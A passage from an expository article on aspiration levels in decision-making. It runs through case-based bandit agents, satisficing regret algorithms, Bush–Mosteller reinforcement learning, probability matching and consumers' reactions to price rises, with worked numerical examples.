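The agent chooses an arm by its total score U, but adjusts its aspiration level using the best average, the measure V uses. Gilboa and Schmeidler acknowledged that this looks inconsistent. They defended it with the distinction they had drawn for the diner, between what one wants to do now and what one thinks of an act. The aspiration level depends on what the agent can hope for, which depends on how good the acts are.

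There is also a practical reason, since neither measure seems to guarantee optimal choice if the agent uses it for both purposes. An agent that used V throughout might, like the diner, never return to an arm that started badly. Take the two coins that come up heads with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, and suppose H starts above 1, so that the agent tosses both. There is an 8 per cent chance that the better coin first lands tails and the worse coin first lands heads. The better coin's average is then 0, and the worse coin's average will fall from 1 but can never reach 0, so the agent tosses the worse coin for ever. Raising H doesn't change this.

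An agent that chooses by U would return to the better coin. Suppose it has tossed the worse coin 100 times, with an average payoff of 0.4, and then sets H to 1.4. The worse coin now scores −100 and the better one −1.4.

Using U for both purposes also fails because a total grows or shrinks with every pull, so an aspiration level that followed the best total need not converge. Gilboa and Schmeidler added that it was not obvious how to define such a rule.

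Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, defended the sum without relying on changing tastes. Their agent uses the same score with a fixed aspiration level. Suppose it has tried one arm seven times, averaging 0.4, and another twice, averaging 0.6. If H is 0.3, the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, and the agent prefers the arm with more trials, even though its average is lower, because two good results from the other arm may be luck. If H is 0.7, the scores are −2.1 and −0.2, and the agent prefers the arm with fewer trials, which is more likely to turn out better than its results so far. The sum therefore makes the agent cautious when it is satisfied and adventurous when it is not. This partly answers the objection that U rewards mere repetition, but only where payoffs are random.

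The outcome also depends on H following the best average payoff rather than, for example, the best single payoff. Guerdjikova (2004), in *Case-Based Decision Theory and Financial Markets*, studied an optimistic investor who always aims for the highest payoff received so far. With the two coins, that payoff is a dollar once either has come up heads. The coins then fall short of it by 20 and 60 cents on average, so the investor tosses the better one three times as often as the other and earns 70 cents a toss. The investor remembers every toss but earns the same as the win-stay lose-shift agent. A pessimist who aims only for the lowest payoff so far ends up tossing a single coin, which may be the worse one.

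### Re-evaluating old results

When the aspiration level H falls from 10 to 4, Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent reassesses its early payoffs and finds them less disappointing than it did at the time. Theorem 1 would fail if the agent instead stored only its original feeling about each result, as a net payoff that never changes.

The earlier example, with a steady arm that pays 2 and a risky arm that pays 6 or 0, shows why when α = 0.5. The agent starts with H = 1,000, pulls the risky arm first and gets 0. It stores a net payoff of −1,000 for that arm. H drops to 500, and the agent tries the steady arm, which adds −498 to that arm's score. H then drops to 251, and another pull adds −249. Each further pull adds half as much as the one before, so the steady arm's score never falls below −996. The risky arm's score stays at −1,000, so the agent never pulls it again.

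Raising the starting level doesn't bring this agent back to the risky arm. For any starting level H₁ above 4, the risky arm's score is −H₁, and the steady arm's score never falls below −(H₁ − 4). By contrast, an agent that re-evaluates its past results against the current level returns to the risky arm in period 4. H is then 126.5, so the risky arm scores −126.5 from one pull and the steady arm scores −249 from two.

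Gilboa and Schmeidler accepted that storing the original feelings might be psychologically plausible, but considered re-evaluation more rational because it compares all results with the same standard. Theorem 2 holds either way. In every ambitious period, each arm's expected net payoff is at least a fixed amount below zero, which is enough to make the agent try every arm infinitely often.

### Acts that resemble one another

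Both theorems assume a finite number of arms. With infinitely many, an agent with a high aspiration level would keep trying new ones forever, since every untried arm scores zero. In practice, an infinite set of acts usually has some structure. For example, a seller who has tried a price of $20 has a good idea of what would happen at $20.01. Gilboa and Schmeidler expected a similar optimality result to hold if the agent took such similarities between acts into account.

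*Case-based learning with different similarity functions* (Guerdjikova, 2008) showed that in general it does not. The outcome depends on how fast similarity declines as two acts become more different. If the similarity function is concave, declining slowly at first and then faster, the agent ends up choosing only corner acts, which lie at the edge of the range. An earlier version, *A note on case-based optimization with a non-degenerate similarity function* (Guerdjikova, 2004), specifies that the agent chooses the best of the corner acts.

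For example, suppose a saver divides some money between stocks and bonds, and the corner acts are to put everything into one or the other. The saver has tried each corner once, and each fell short of the aspiration level by 1. Let the similarity between two acts be 1 − d², where d is the difference between the fractions of the money that go into stocks. An even split differs by 0.5 from both corners, so its similarity to each is 0.75, and its score is −(0.75 + 0.75) = −1.5. Putting everything into stocks has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to the other corner, so its score is −1. The saver goes back to a corner because the even split's score counts three quarters of both shortfalls, while a corner's score counts only its own. As long as every result falls short, one of the corners always has the highest score with this similarity function, so the saver never finds out what an even split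 would pay, even if it is the best choice.

If similarity instead drops steeply at first, to ¼ at a difference of 0.5 and 1/16 at a difference of 1, the even split scores −½ and the corners score −17/16 each, so the saver tries the even split next. Guerdjikova's repair uses this effect. She gave the similarity function convex regions, in which similarity drops quickly and then levels off, and modified the rule for adjusting the aspiration level. If the function is convex enough, the agent's behaviour comes as close to optimal as one likes. A failure then counts heavily only against very similar acts, and the others remain almost as independent as separate arms.

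In standard theory, an investor with a concave utility function dislikes risk and so has a reason to diversify. According to *Preference for diversification with similarity considerations*, a case-based investor with the same kind of utility function will not diversify if their similarity function is also concave and their aspiration level is relatively high.

### What the agent loses along the way

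Both theorems describe the long-run share of pulls and neither gives a speed of convergence, so a gambler with fifty pulls left cannot use them to work out how many will go to the worse arm. Theorem 2 holds whether the ambitious periods come at 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, or at a million, a trillion and so on. With the second schedule, an agent could spend its first million periods locked in to the worse arm.

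Bandit researchers usually measure such losses by regret, the difference between what the agent can expect to earn and what it would have earned by always pulling the best arm. In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that regret must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pulls if the agent starts without information about the payoffs and does reasonably well in every gamble.

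By this measure, even a small ε in Theorem 1 can lead to a large loss. If the agent has a 1 per cent chance of locking in to an arm that yields 1 less per pull than the best, its expected loss is about 10,000 over a million pulls and grows in proportion to the number of pulls. Under Theorem 2, the agent pulls every inferior arm infinitely often, so its total loss also grows without limit, although the average loss per pull goes to zero. Lai and Robbins's result shows that some growth is unavoidable when the agent doesn't know the payoffs in advance.

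An agent that only wants to reach a fixed aspiration level can do better by its own standard. Its satisficing regret counts a pull as a loss only if the arm's mean is below H:

satisficing regret = Σ max{H − μ, 0}

The sum runs over all pulls, and μ is the mean of the arm the agent pulled. A very good arm in one period doesn't make up for a poor one in another. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), an early study of such goals, found that regret can stay below a fixed limit, however long the gamble lasts, if the agent needs only to be sufficiently confident that its arm is good enough.

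Tamatsukuri and Takahashi have two results for their agent, which chooses by U with a fixed H. If at least one arm has a mean above H, the agent eventually pulls only such arms. If H is also halfway between the means of the two best arms, even ordinary regret stays finite. With the coins, this level would be 60 cents. Their proof of the second result uses some approximations, and they checked it with simulations. The second result doesn't contradict Lai and Robbins, because an agent whose H lies between the two best means already has information about the payoffs. Sometimes H comes from a need instead. An animal that must find food every second day to survive needs a feeding ground where it finds food at least half the time, whether or not a better one exists.

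Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, designed an algorithm called SELECT that works in rounds:

1. It runs an ordinary bandit algorithm for a while and picks one of that algorithm's pulls at random. The arm from that pull becomes the candidate.
2. It pulls the candidate a set number of times to collect evidence.
3. It keeps pulling the candidate as long as a cautious estimate of its mean, the average minus a margin for error, is at least H. When the estimate falls below H, a new and longer round begins.

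If the best arm's mean is above H, the expected satisficing regret stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of pulls. Each round adds roughly twice as much regret as the one before, but once the rounds are long enough, the chance that one ends and another begins is at most a quarter, so the expected regret from all future rounds adds up to a finite amount.

For K arms, the limit is about K/Δ, ignoring logarithmic factors, where Δ is the best arm's mean minus H. Feng and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in every such gamble. An agent that lowers H from just below the best mean to well below it therefore gets a much lower limit on its loss, but it may settle for a worse arm. An agent that explores for a fixed time and then commits to one arm has no such guarantee, because there is always some chance that it commits to a bad arm forever, and Theorem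 1 leaves the same kind of risk.

Some of SELECT's runs are much worse than its average loss suggests. Feng and colleagues found that the probability of a huge loss can shrink quite slowly as the loss gets larger, so they designed a second version, SELECT-LITE, whose rounds lengthen more gradually and whose margin for error is wider. SELECT-LITE makes very large losses far less likely, and its expected loss still has a fixed limit.

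If H is above every arm's mean, every pull adds to satisficing regret, which therefore grows in proportion to time whatever the agent does. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) notes that one can then compare methods only by how fast their losses rise. Feng and colleagues switch to ordinary regret in this case and show that SELECT's regret grows at most like the square root of the number of pulls, again apart from logarithmic factors. SELECT handles an unreachable aspiration level without lowering it because its first step always searches for the best arm.

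Researchers have since extended these guarantees to more complicated choices. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026) proves that satisficing regret can stay bounded when each choice combines several parts, such as a radio beam and a data rate for each user of a wireless network. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) adapts the cycle of searching, sampling and testing to an agent with limited resources.

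All these bounds, like Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorems, require payoff distributions that never change. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, divided time into L stretches, with fixed distributions within each stretch and at least one arm above H in all of them. If the agent knew when the changes came, it could start afresh each time, and its loss would depend only on the number of stretches. If it doesn't know, the lowest loss that any method can guarantee grows like L log T, where T is the number of pulls. Even with a single change, no method can guarantee that the loss stays below a fixed limit as T grows. The agent will leave good arms too often if it reacts to every bad run, but waiting for stronger evidence prolongs its losses when an arm has turned bad.

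A realistic agent can be especially slow to notice a change, because it averages over its whole history. Suppose that the better arm has paid 3 a thousand times and then pays only 1, while the other arm still pays 2. The first arm's average stays above 2 for the next thousand pulls, and H follows that average down. Suppose also that α is 0.5, that the agent had tried the other arm only once before the change, and that no ambitious period intervenes. The agent then tries that arm only about ten times in the first 800 periods after the change. Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed limit on satisficing regret is still possible when the arms change, provided that one arm is always above H and no arm that was good enough ever stops being so.

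## A learner who keeps only probabilities, not a record of cases

A gambler who re-evaluates old results has to remember every payoff, or at least how often it pulled each arm and the arm's average payoff. A simpler learner with two acts remembers only its aspiration level and the probability that it will choose the first act. After each choice, the learner becomes more likely to repeat the act if the payoff was good and less likely if it was bad, and then forgets the payoff.

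### The Bush–Mosteller rule

William Estes in 1950, and Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller in 1955, introduced learning models of this kind to psychology. Later versions of the Bush–Mosteller rule include an aspiration level H. Let p be the probability of choosing act A, so that the learner chooses B with probability 1 − p. After a payoff r, the learner works out a stimulus

s = λ(r − H)

which is the net payoff multiplied by a learning rate λ. The learning rate must be small enough to keep s between −1 and 1. The new value of p depends on the act and on the sign of s:

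| Act chosen | Payoff above H | Payoff below H |
|---|---|---|
| A | p + (1 − p)s | p + ps |
| B | p − ps | p − (1 − p)s |

A satisfying payoff moves the probability of the chosen act part of the way towards 1, and a disappointing one moves it part of the way towards 0. The aspiration level then moves towards the payoff:

H(t + 1) = αH(t) + (1 − α)r(t)

Gilboa and Schmeidler's realistic rule has the same form, but its H follows the best average so far, which this learner does not know. If α is 1, H never changes. Tanabe and Masuda (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, identify this case with the classical Bush–Mosteller model.

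Suppose the learner tosses Robbins's two coins, which pay a dollar for heads, with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.8. It starts with p and H both at 0.5.

| Period | p | H | Toss | s | New p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | A, heads | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.600 | A, tails | −0.300 | 0.438 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.480 | B, heads | 0.260 | 0.324 |
| 4 | 0.324 | 0.584 | B, tails | −0.292 | 0.521 |
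| 5 | 0.521 | 0.467 | A, heads | 0.266 | 0.649 |

The tail in period 2 lowers the probability of choosing coin A by more than the head in period 1 raised it, partly because that head had raised H. After five tosses, the learner keeps only p = 0.649 and H = 0.574. Any other history ending in the same two numbers would lead to the same behaviour from then on. *Network formation by reinforcement learning* reports that Bush and Mosteller called this property "independence of path". In their model, the next probabilities depend only on the present ones, the act chosen and its payoff.

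The rule is a gradual form of win-stay lose-shift. *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration* (Masuda and Nakamura, 2018) uses a stimulus s whose sensitivity to the net payoff can be adjusted. At maximum sensitivity, s is always 1 or −1, so the probability p jumps to 1 or 0 after every payoff. If the aspiration level H is also fixed, the rule is exactly win-stay lose-shift.

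### The average direction of learning

*Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin, 2000) examines how such a learner fares in the long run when its aspiration level follows its payoffs. Börgers and Sarin found that this adjustment can help by preventing the learner from being dissatisfied with even the best act. Their working paper, *Naive Reinforcement Learning With Endogenous Aspiration*, adds that in a large class of problems the adjustment also keeps the learner from maximizing its expected payoff.

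Both results are easier to understand in continuous time. As the periods become shorter, the learner changes p and H by correspondingly smaller steps. Each payoff then matters less, but many more payoffs arrive in any stretch of time, so good and bad luck largely cancel out. In the limit, p and H follow a smooth path determined by their average direction of change.

Let μ_A and μ_B be the mean payoffs of the two acts. Let D be the average shortfall, which is the expected value of max{H − r, 0} given how often the learner chooses each act. If we weight the four entries in the table of formulas by how often they occur, the average change in p, divided by λ, is

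p(1 − p)(μ_A − μ_B) + (1 − 2p)D

The term with the two means moves the learner towards the better act. On its own, it gives the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a type spreads through a population when it reproduces faster than average. The term with D pulls p towards one half, because each disappointment lowers the probability of the act that caused it, and that is usually the act the learner chooses most often.

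If no payoff ever falls below the aspiration level, D is zero and only the replicator term is left. Börgers and Sarin, in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, had already compared Bush and Mosteller's theory with biological evolution. They showed when the learning model also becomes the replicator process in continuous time, and found that this process remains important even when those conditions fail.

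### When adjustment helps

Suppose act A always pays 7, act B always pays 4, and H is fixed at 8. Both acts fall short of H, A by 1 and B by 4. The two terms cancel when p/(1 − p) equals the square root of 4/1, so the learner settles at choosing A two thirds of the time and earns 6 on average. A win-stay lose-shift agent would choose A half the time, and the consumer who adds up past shortfalls would choose it four times in five.

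If the aspiration level H adjusts, it drifts down towards the learner's average payoff, which is below 7 as long as the learner sometimes chooses B. A payoff of 7 then satisfies the learner, while a payoff of 4 still disappoints it. The learner shifts towards A, its average payoff rises towards 7, and H follows. In the long run, the learner chooses A almost all the time.

Adjusting the aspiration level can also help a learner whose level is too low. If H is fixed at 0, both acts satisfy the learner. On the smooth path, which leaves out luck, p still rises to 1 because a payoff of 7 reinforces more strongly than a payoff of 4. With luck included, a learner that starts at p = 0.5 with λ = 0.1 has a 22 per cent chance of choosing B in every period for ever, because each payoff of 4 cuts the probability of A by 40 per cent. With λ = 0.01, that chance is less than one in a million.

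If H starts at 0 and adjusts with α = 0.8, it rises towards 4 during a long run of B, so each payoff of 4 reinforces B less than the one before. With λ = 0.1, the probability of A never falls below 5 per cent during such a run, so the learner eventually tries A. The payoff of 7 then raises p to about a third. A case-based agent that followed the realistic rule from the same start could keep choosing B forever.

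### Why the learner matches probabilities

When payoffs are random, even the better act sometimes disappoints. Suppose the learner has to guess which of two lights will come on next and earns a dollar for a correct guess. The left light comes on 80 per cent of the time, whatever happened before. Always guessing left earns an average of 80 cents a guess. Probability matching means guessing left 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent, which earns an average of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 cents.

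A learner with H fixed at 0.5 settles at exactly this split. Let p be the probability of guessing left. At p = 0.8, the learner guesses left correctly in 64 per cent of periods, and each success raises p by a fraction of the 0.2 gap between p and 1. It guesses left wrongly in 16 per cent of periods, and each failure lowers p by the same fraction of 0.8. Since 0.64 × 0.2 equals 0.16 × 0.8, the two effects cancel. The effects of guessing right cancel in the same way.

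When p is above 0.8, failures outweigh successes. At p = 0.95, a correct left guess closes a fraction of the 0.05 gap between p and 1, while a wrong one removes the same fraction of 0.95, so a failure moves p 19 times as far as a success. The left light would have to come on at least 95 per cent of the time to keep p at 0.95.

The resting point depends on the aspiration level. On the smooth path, the long-run results are:

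| Aspiration level | Share of left guesses | Earnings per guess |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 96% | 78 cents |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 80% | 68 cents |
| Fixed at 1 | 67% | 60 cents |
| Fixed at 2 | 55% | 53 cents |
| Adjusting | 75% | 65 cents |

The learner that adjusts its aspiration level does better than one whose level is fixed too high, but much worse than one whose level is fixed at 0.1. As its guesses improve, its aspiration level rises with its earnings, so each wrong guess falls further short of that level and pushes the learner further from the better option. With Robbins's coins, it ends up tossing the better one about 69 per cent of the time and earns 68 cents a toss, slightly less than the 70 cents of win-stay lose-shift.

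This problem also arises beyond the two lights. If the learner settled on a single act, H would settle at that act's mean payoff. An act with random payoffs sometimes yields less than its mean, and each such payoff would push the learner away again. The learner can therefore settle completely only on an act whose payoff never varies.

Psychologists and experimental economists have often reported probability matching in people. Rivas (2011) showed that reinforcement learning can produce it in the learner's long-run frequencies and, if learning is slow enough, in its probabilities too. Rivas also considered environments in which the learner sees what the other act would have paid. No rule in the family that Rivas calls quasi-linear chooses optimally in all of these environments.

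The learner can also develop a bias towards safe acts. Burgos (2002), in *Learning to deal with risk*, simulated several kinds of reinforcement learner, including Börgers and Sarin's, choosing between two gambles with the same mean but different spreads. On average the learners came to prefer the safer gamble, especially when its payoff was certain. The average direction of learning cannot explain this preference, since with equal means it leads to an even split. One likely reason is that the individual steps differ in size. When H is close to the common mean, a sure payoff barely changes p, while every risky payoff moves it. A learner that has drifted towards the safe act therefore tends to stay there longer than one that has drifted towards the risky act.

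### An agent that knows the gambles but not what to aim for

The learner's difficulty comes from how it turns satisfaction into choice, and a moving aspiration level need not cause this difficulty under another switching rule. DellaVigna and LiCalzi (2001), in *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world*, studied an agent whose aspiration level is the average of an arbitrary starting value and all the payoffs it has received. Each period, the agent chooses the lottery most likely to pay at least its target. The agent may be unsure what its target should be, in which case the target has a symmetric probability distribution centred on the aspiration level.

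This agent has a large advantage over Börgers and Sarin's, because it knows the probabilities of every lottery. All it has to learn is what to aim for. For a known target and normally distributed payoffs, the most promising lottery is the one with the highest value of

(μ − H)/σ

where μ is the lottery's mean and σ its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the payoffs vary.

Suppose one lottery has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4. If the target H is 0, the steadier lottery meets it 98 per cent of the time and the riskier one 77 per cent, so the agent chooses the steadier lottery. The agent's average payoff then approaches 2. Once H passes 1⅔, the riskier lottery is more likely to meet the target, and the agent switches to it. H then moves towards 3, and at that level the agent still prefers the lottery with the higher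 mean.

An agent whose aspiration level, H, is too high takes more risk. Suppose the better lottery has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the worse one has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4. If H is 5, the better lottery reaches it only 2 per cent of the time and the worse one 23 per cent, so the agent chooses the worse one. The poor results lower H, and once it falls below 3⅓ the agent returns to the better lottery.

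DellaVigna and LiCalzi proved that H converges to the highest available mean with probability 1 under two conditions. The payoffs of every lottery must be distributed symmetrically around its mean, over the whole range of numbers. The agent must also be strictly ambitious, meaning that whenever H is below the highest mean by a given margin, the agent chooses a lottery whose mean exceeds H by at least some fixed amount.

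Symmetry matters because a symmetric lottery has a better than even chance of reaching H exactly when its mean is above H. If H is below the highest mean, at least one lottery has such a chance, so the agent picks a lottery whose mean exceeds H, and H tends to rise. If H is above the highest mean, every lottery pays less than H on average, and H tends to fall. Each new payoff also changes the average by less than the one before, so luck cannot keep H away from the highest mean forever.

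The agent thus ends up making risk-neutral choices, as if it cared only about expected value, although its attitude to risk does not change. It remains cautious when it expects to meet its target and willing to gamble when it expects to miss, a pattern that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented in people.

Without symmetry, the result can fail in two ways. Suppose the agent can choose between a normal lottery with mean 0 and standard deviation 20, and one that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 11 with probability 0.1. The second has a mean of 2, and the agent prefers it as long as H is at most 1. But its payoffs raise H above 1, and the agent then switches to the normal lottery. The normal lottery's payoffs eventually bring H down again, and the agent switches back. This repeats forever, in longer and longer cycles.

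If the payoffs of 1 and 11 are replaced with −1 and 10, the mean of this lottery is 0.1, but the agent prefers the normal lottery whenever H is above −1. H therefore settles at 0, and the agent keeps choosing the normal lottery even though its mean is lower.

DellaVigna and LiCalzi predicted that experienced people's choices among symmetric lotteries would be closer to risk-neutral than beginners' choices, but they knew of no relevant experiments.

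### What the missing record costs

A learner that keeps only p, its probability of choosing A, and H, its aspiration level, cannot re-evaluate past payoffs when H changes. Suppose A always pays 7 and B always pays 6. The learner starts with p = 0.5 and H = 10, where λ = 0.1 and H adjusts quickly (α = 0.2). It chooses A first, and the payoff is well below H, so p falls to 0.35 and H to 7.6. It then chooses B twice. Because H is now lower, the payoffs of 6 fall short of it by much less, and p recovers only to 0.47. H is then 6.06, and the learner slightly favours B, the worse act.

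A case-based agent with the same experiences would compare all three payoffs with the current aspiration level. It would score A at 7 − 6.06 = 0.94 and B at about −0.13, and so choose A at once. The learner can correct its mistake only by choosing A again. If early disappointments had pushed p down to 0.05, it would take about 20 periods on average to do so, if p stayed constant.

The effect of early luck can last for ever if H is fixed below every payoff, as in the run of B that had a 22 per cent chance. When payoffs fall below H, that effect fades, but so does everything else the learner has found out. Suppose it has tossed Robbins's coins thousands of times and has p = 0.7 and H = 0.68. With λ = 0.5, a single tail on the better coin lowers p to 0.46, so the learner then favours the worse coin. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent also leaves the better arm now and then, but it does so less and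 less often because it keeps a record of past cases.

The learner would not need a full record to do better. Beggs (2021), in *Reference Points and Learning*, describes learners that keep an estimate W of what each act is worth. After a payoff r, such a learner replaces the estimate for the chosen act with

W + a(r − W)

where a sets the size of the step. The difference r − W is again a measure of disappointment or elation, but here each act has its own reference point. A disappointing payoff lowers the estimate for that act, and the learner can still prefer the act as long as its estimate is the highest.

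In the guessing task, the two estimates approach 0.8 and 0.2 if the steps shrink at a suitable rate and the learner keeps trying both options. For example, the learner might follow the higher estimate 90 per cent of the time and pick at random otherwise. It would then guess left 95 per cent of the time and earn an average of 77 cents a guess, compared with 65 cents for the learner that adjusts a single aspiration level.

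Beggs also considered learners that react more strongly to losses than to gains. Each estimate then settles where the weighted gains and losses balance. If a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain, the estimate for guessing left settles at 67 cents, although the guess earns 80 cents on average. The learner would therefore come to prefer a sure 70 cents, even with unlimited experience of both options.

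## A loyal customer facing a price rise

The reinforcement learner chose between acts with fixed payoff distributions, but a customer's payoff from a familiar product can fall suddenly when the seller raises the price. In standard consumer theory, a demand curve gives the amount a person would buy at each price, and a price change moves the person along the curve without changing their preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1994), in *Reaction to Price Changes and Aspiration Level Adjustments*, argued that trading in a market and learning about it partly shape what people want, so that "preferences determine actions which, in turn, determine preferences".

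Economists already accepted that addiction and advertising can change tastes. Gilboa and Schmeidler extended the point to every product a satisficing consumer buys, because the consumer has an aspiration level for each product, and a change in that level can change what the consumer chooses. They analysed two examples of price increases and found that a single consumer's demand could change over time in ways that neoclassical theory does not predict. In the version published in 2001, they still regarded the demand curve as a first approximation, too simple for many purposes.

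### When the customer leaves and whether they return

An aspiration level can affect how a customer reacts to a price rise only if the price is part of the customer's payoff. *Case-Based Consumer Theory* includes price directly in a product's utility, so a price rise lowers the net payoff unless the aspiration level, H, also falls.

A phone customer pays €20 a month for a plan worth €30 to them, so their payoff is 10. This example is not from Gilboa and Schmeidler. After several years, H has also settled at 10. The customer stays as long as the payoff is no more than 2 below H. Without this tolerance, a price rise of one cent would make them leave. After each bill, H moves halfway towards the latest payoff, following the reinforcement learner's rule with α = 0.5.

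The company now raises the price to €24. The payoff drops to 6, which is 4 below H, so the customer leaves, and H falls to 8.

Suppose the only rival offers a plan with a payoff of 8. The customer is satisfied with it and stays with the rival. If the old company then cancels its price rise, its plan will again yield 10, but the customer has no reason to look. A customer with a fixed demand curve would switch back as soon as the price returned to €20.

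Suppose the rival's plan yields only 3. The customer is disappointed again, H falls to 5.5, and they go back to the old company. The €24 plan yields 6, which is now above H, so the customer accepts the price that drove them away two months earlier. With a fixed demand curve, they would make the same decision at €24 every month.

How soon the customer settles depends on how fast H adjusts. If it moves only 5 per cent of the way each month (α = 0.95), the customer switches back and forth between the two companies for ten months before settling with the old one.

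Standard theory can explain some of this behaviour with extra assumptions. A customer who finds switching companies troublesome may also stay with the rival after the price cut. One who did not know how good the rival's plan was may try it and return. Neither explanation requires a change in tastes, so these patterns would not be enough to confirm the aspiration model.

### One large rise or several small ones

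The company could also reach €24 in four steps of €1. The table extends the illustration to a customer whose H adjusts more slowly.

| Price rise | Fast adjustment (α = 0.5) | Slow adjustment (α = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| €4 at once | Leaves at once, 4 below H | Leaves at once, 4 below H |
| €1 a month for four months | Stays, never more than 1.88 below H | Leaves after the third rise, 2.44 below H |
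| €1 every four months, four times | Stays, never more than 1.07 below H | Stays, never more than 1.65 below H |

Each small rise disappoints the customer a little, and H has time to fall before the next one. If the rises come too quickly for H to adjust, the shortfalls build up until they exceed the tolerance. A customer with a fixed demand curve would make the same decision at €24 whichever route the price took, and so would one who compares the two plans each month and leaves once the rival plan's advantage exceeds the trouble of switching. The effect of the route is therefore better evidence for a moving aspiration level than a failure to return after a price cut, although a large rise might also have more effect because it attracts more attention.

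Gradual price rises can keep a customer on a worse plan. If the rival's plan yields 8, a customer who leaves after a sudden rise ends up with 8, while one who gets used to small rises stays on a plan that yields 6.

Taken literally, the rule gives an absurd result if the price rises by €1 every month forever. The fast adjuster's shortfall approaches 2 but never exceeds it, so this customer would keep paying long after the price had passed €30, which is what the plan is worth to them. A complete model would need a limit on how far H can fall, such as the customer's budget or an unwillingness to pay more than the plan is worth.

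A long record with the company can also delay a customer's departure. Suppose the customer uses the cumulative score U, H stays fixed at 8, and the rival is untried and so scores 0. Fifty months at the old price give the company a score of 100. Each month at €24 takes 2 off, so the customer stays for another fifty months. Someone who joined five months before the rise would leave five months after it.

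### How buyers' limits move during a search

A person shopping for a single item also has an aspiration level, the reservation price, which is the most they are willing to pay. Because a lower price is better, raising this limit means lowering one's aspirations. In *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level*, van Baal (2026) gives the example of a shopper who wants to pay at most €600 for a refrigerator. She finds it for €800 and raises her limit to €700. A second seller asks €1,000, and she raises it to €750. She then finds a price of €720, lowers her limit to €730, and eventually buys at €720.

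The €1,000 offer does not itself pull her limit upwards. In van Baal's model, the reservation price moves towards the lowest price found so far, which is still €800 at that point. The model adapts one that Lewin, Dembo and their colleagues outlined in 1944, in which people adjust their goals to their performance. If R is the reservation price and M the lowest price so far, the new reservation price is

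b₀ + b₁R + b₊ max{0, M − R} + b₋ min{0, M − R}

The coefficient b₊ measures how strongly the shopper reacts when the lowest price is above their limit, and b₋ measures the reaction when it is below. Van Baal expected b₋ to be larger than b₊, and expected b₀ to be negative because people tend to become more ambitious during a task.

To test the model, van Baal recruited 450 people from a market research panel and used the data from 428 of them, aged 15 to 79. Each went through eight simulated shopping situations online, starting each one with 600 experimental euros. They could buy an unnamed product with a resale value of €100 or €400. There were five or ten sellers, and each visit cost €5 or €20. Prices averaged about 90 per cent of the resale value. Participants received €3 and could win a €20 voucher. Finishing with more experimental money improved their chance of winning it.

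Participants stated their reservation price before the first visit and after every visit that did not end in a purchase. The computer would then draw a random price, and they would buy at that price if it did not exceed their stated price. Their answer affected whether they bought but not what they paid, so they had nothing to gain by misstating it. Van Baal blocked these automatic purchases in the eight main situations because they would have ended the search early for people with high reservation prices. They remained possible in three extra rounds to keep the procedure credible.

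The estimated equation was

−2.58 + 0.98R + 0.35 max{0, M − R} + 0.78 min{0, M − R}

Suppose a shopper's limit is €80. If the lowest price so far is €60, the new limit under the equation is about €60. If the lowest price is €100, the limit rises only to about €83, because the general tendency to lower it offsets much of the effect of the higher price. The limit rises only if the lowest price is above about €92.50.

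Van Baal's model had a typical error of €17.66, compared with €21.71 for a model that predicts each reservation price from the previous one alone. Both explain at least 97 per cent of the variation, largely because a participant's last answer predicts the next one well. On a smaller set of observations, van Baal's model had a typical error of €14.31, compared with €20.73 for a model based on what an optimal searcher would consider, such as the average and spread of the prices seen. Van Baal's model had an advantage in that comparison because only it used the participant's previous answer.

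The evidence that limits fall faster than they rise is weaker. Using the same coefficient for both directions increased the typical error by only 10 cents. If the two speeds were equal, chance would produce a difference this large in the expected direction about one time in ten. The ratio of the two coefficients, 2.23, is close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. But the estimate of b₋ is too imprecise for the match to mean much.

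Van Baal interprets the results as support for the circular relation between prices and preferences that Gilboa and Schmeidler described. The results show that reservation prices respond to prices, but not that tastes change. The resale value fixed what the product was worth to each participant, so high prices probably changed how low a price participants thought they could find. Van Baal acknowledges that an optimal searcher who did not know the range of prices could also become willing to pay more after seeing high ones. The experiment also covers a few minutes of searching for one product, while the phone customer gets used to a price over months of repeated purchases.

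### Sellers who try to move the aspiration level

Sellers can profit if seeing high prices makes buyers willing to pay more. Van Baal suggests that competition protects buyers because they see low prices while searching. Papi (2017), in *Price Competition with Satisficing Consumers*, studied two competing sellers who can use marketing to influence a buyer's aspiration price, the price the buyer regards as satisfactory. For example, a shop can display a worse bicycle next to the one it wants to sell, or announce that stock is running out.

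The sellers offer the same good, which costs them nothing to produce and is worth 1 to the buyer. Each chooses a price from 0 to 1 and a high or low level of marketing. The buyer starts at one of the two shops at random and buys there if the price is no higher than their aspiration price. Otherwise, they visit the other shop and take the cheaper offer.

If both sellers choose low marketing, the aspiration price is 0 and the buyer always compares prices. If both choose high marketing, it is 1 and the buyer never does. If only one chooses high marketing, the aspiration price lies in between, and it is at least as high when the buyer starts at that seller's shop as when the buyer starts at the other. Suppose it is 0.6 when the buyer starts at the high-marketing shop.

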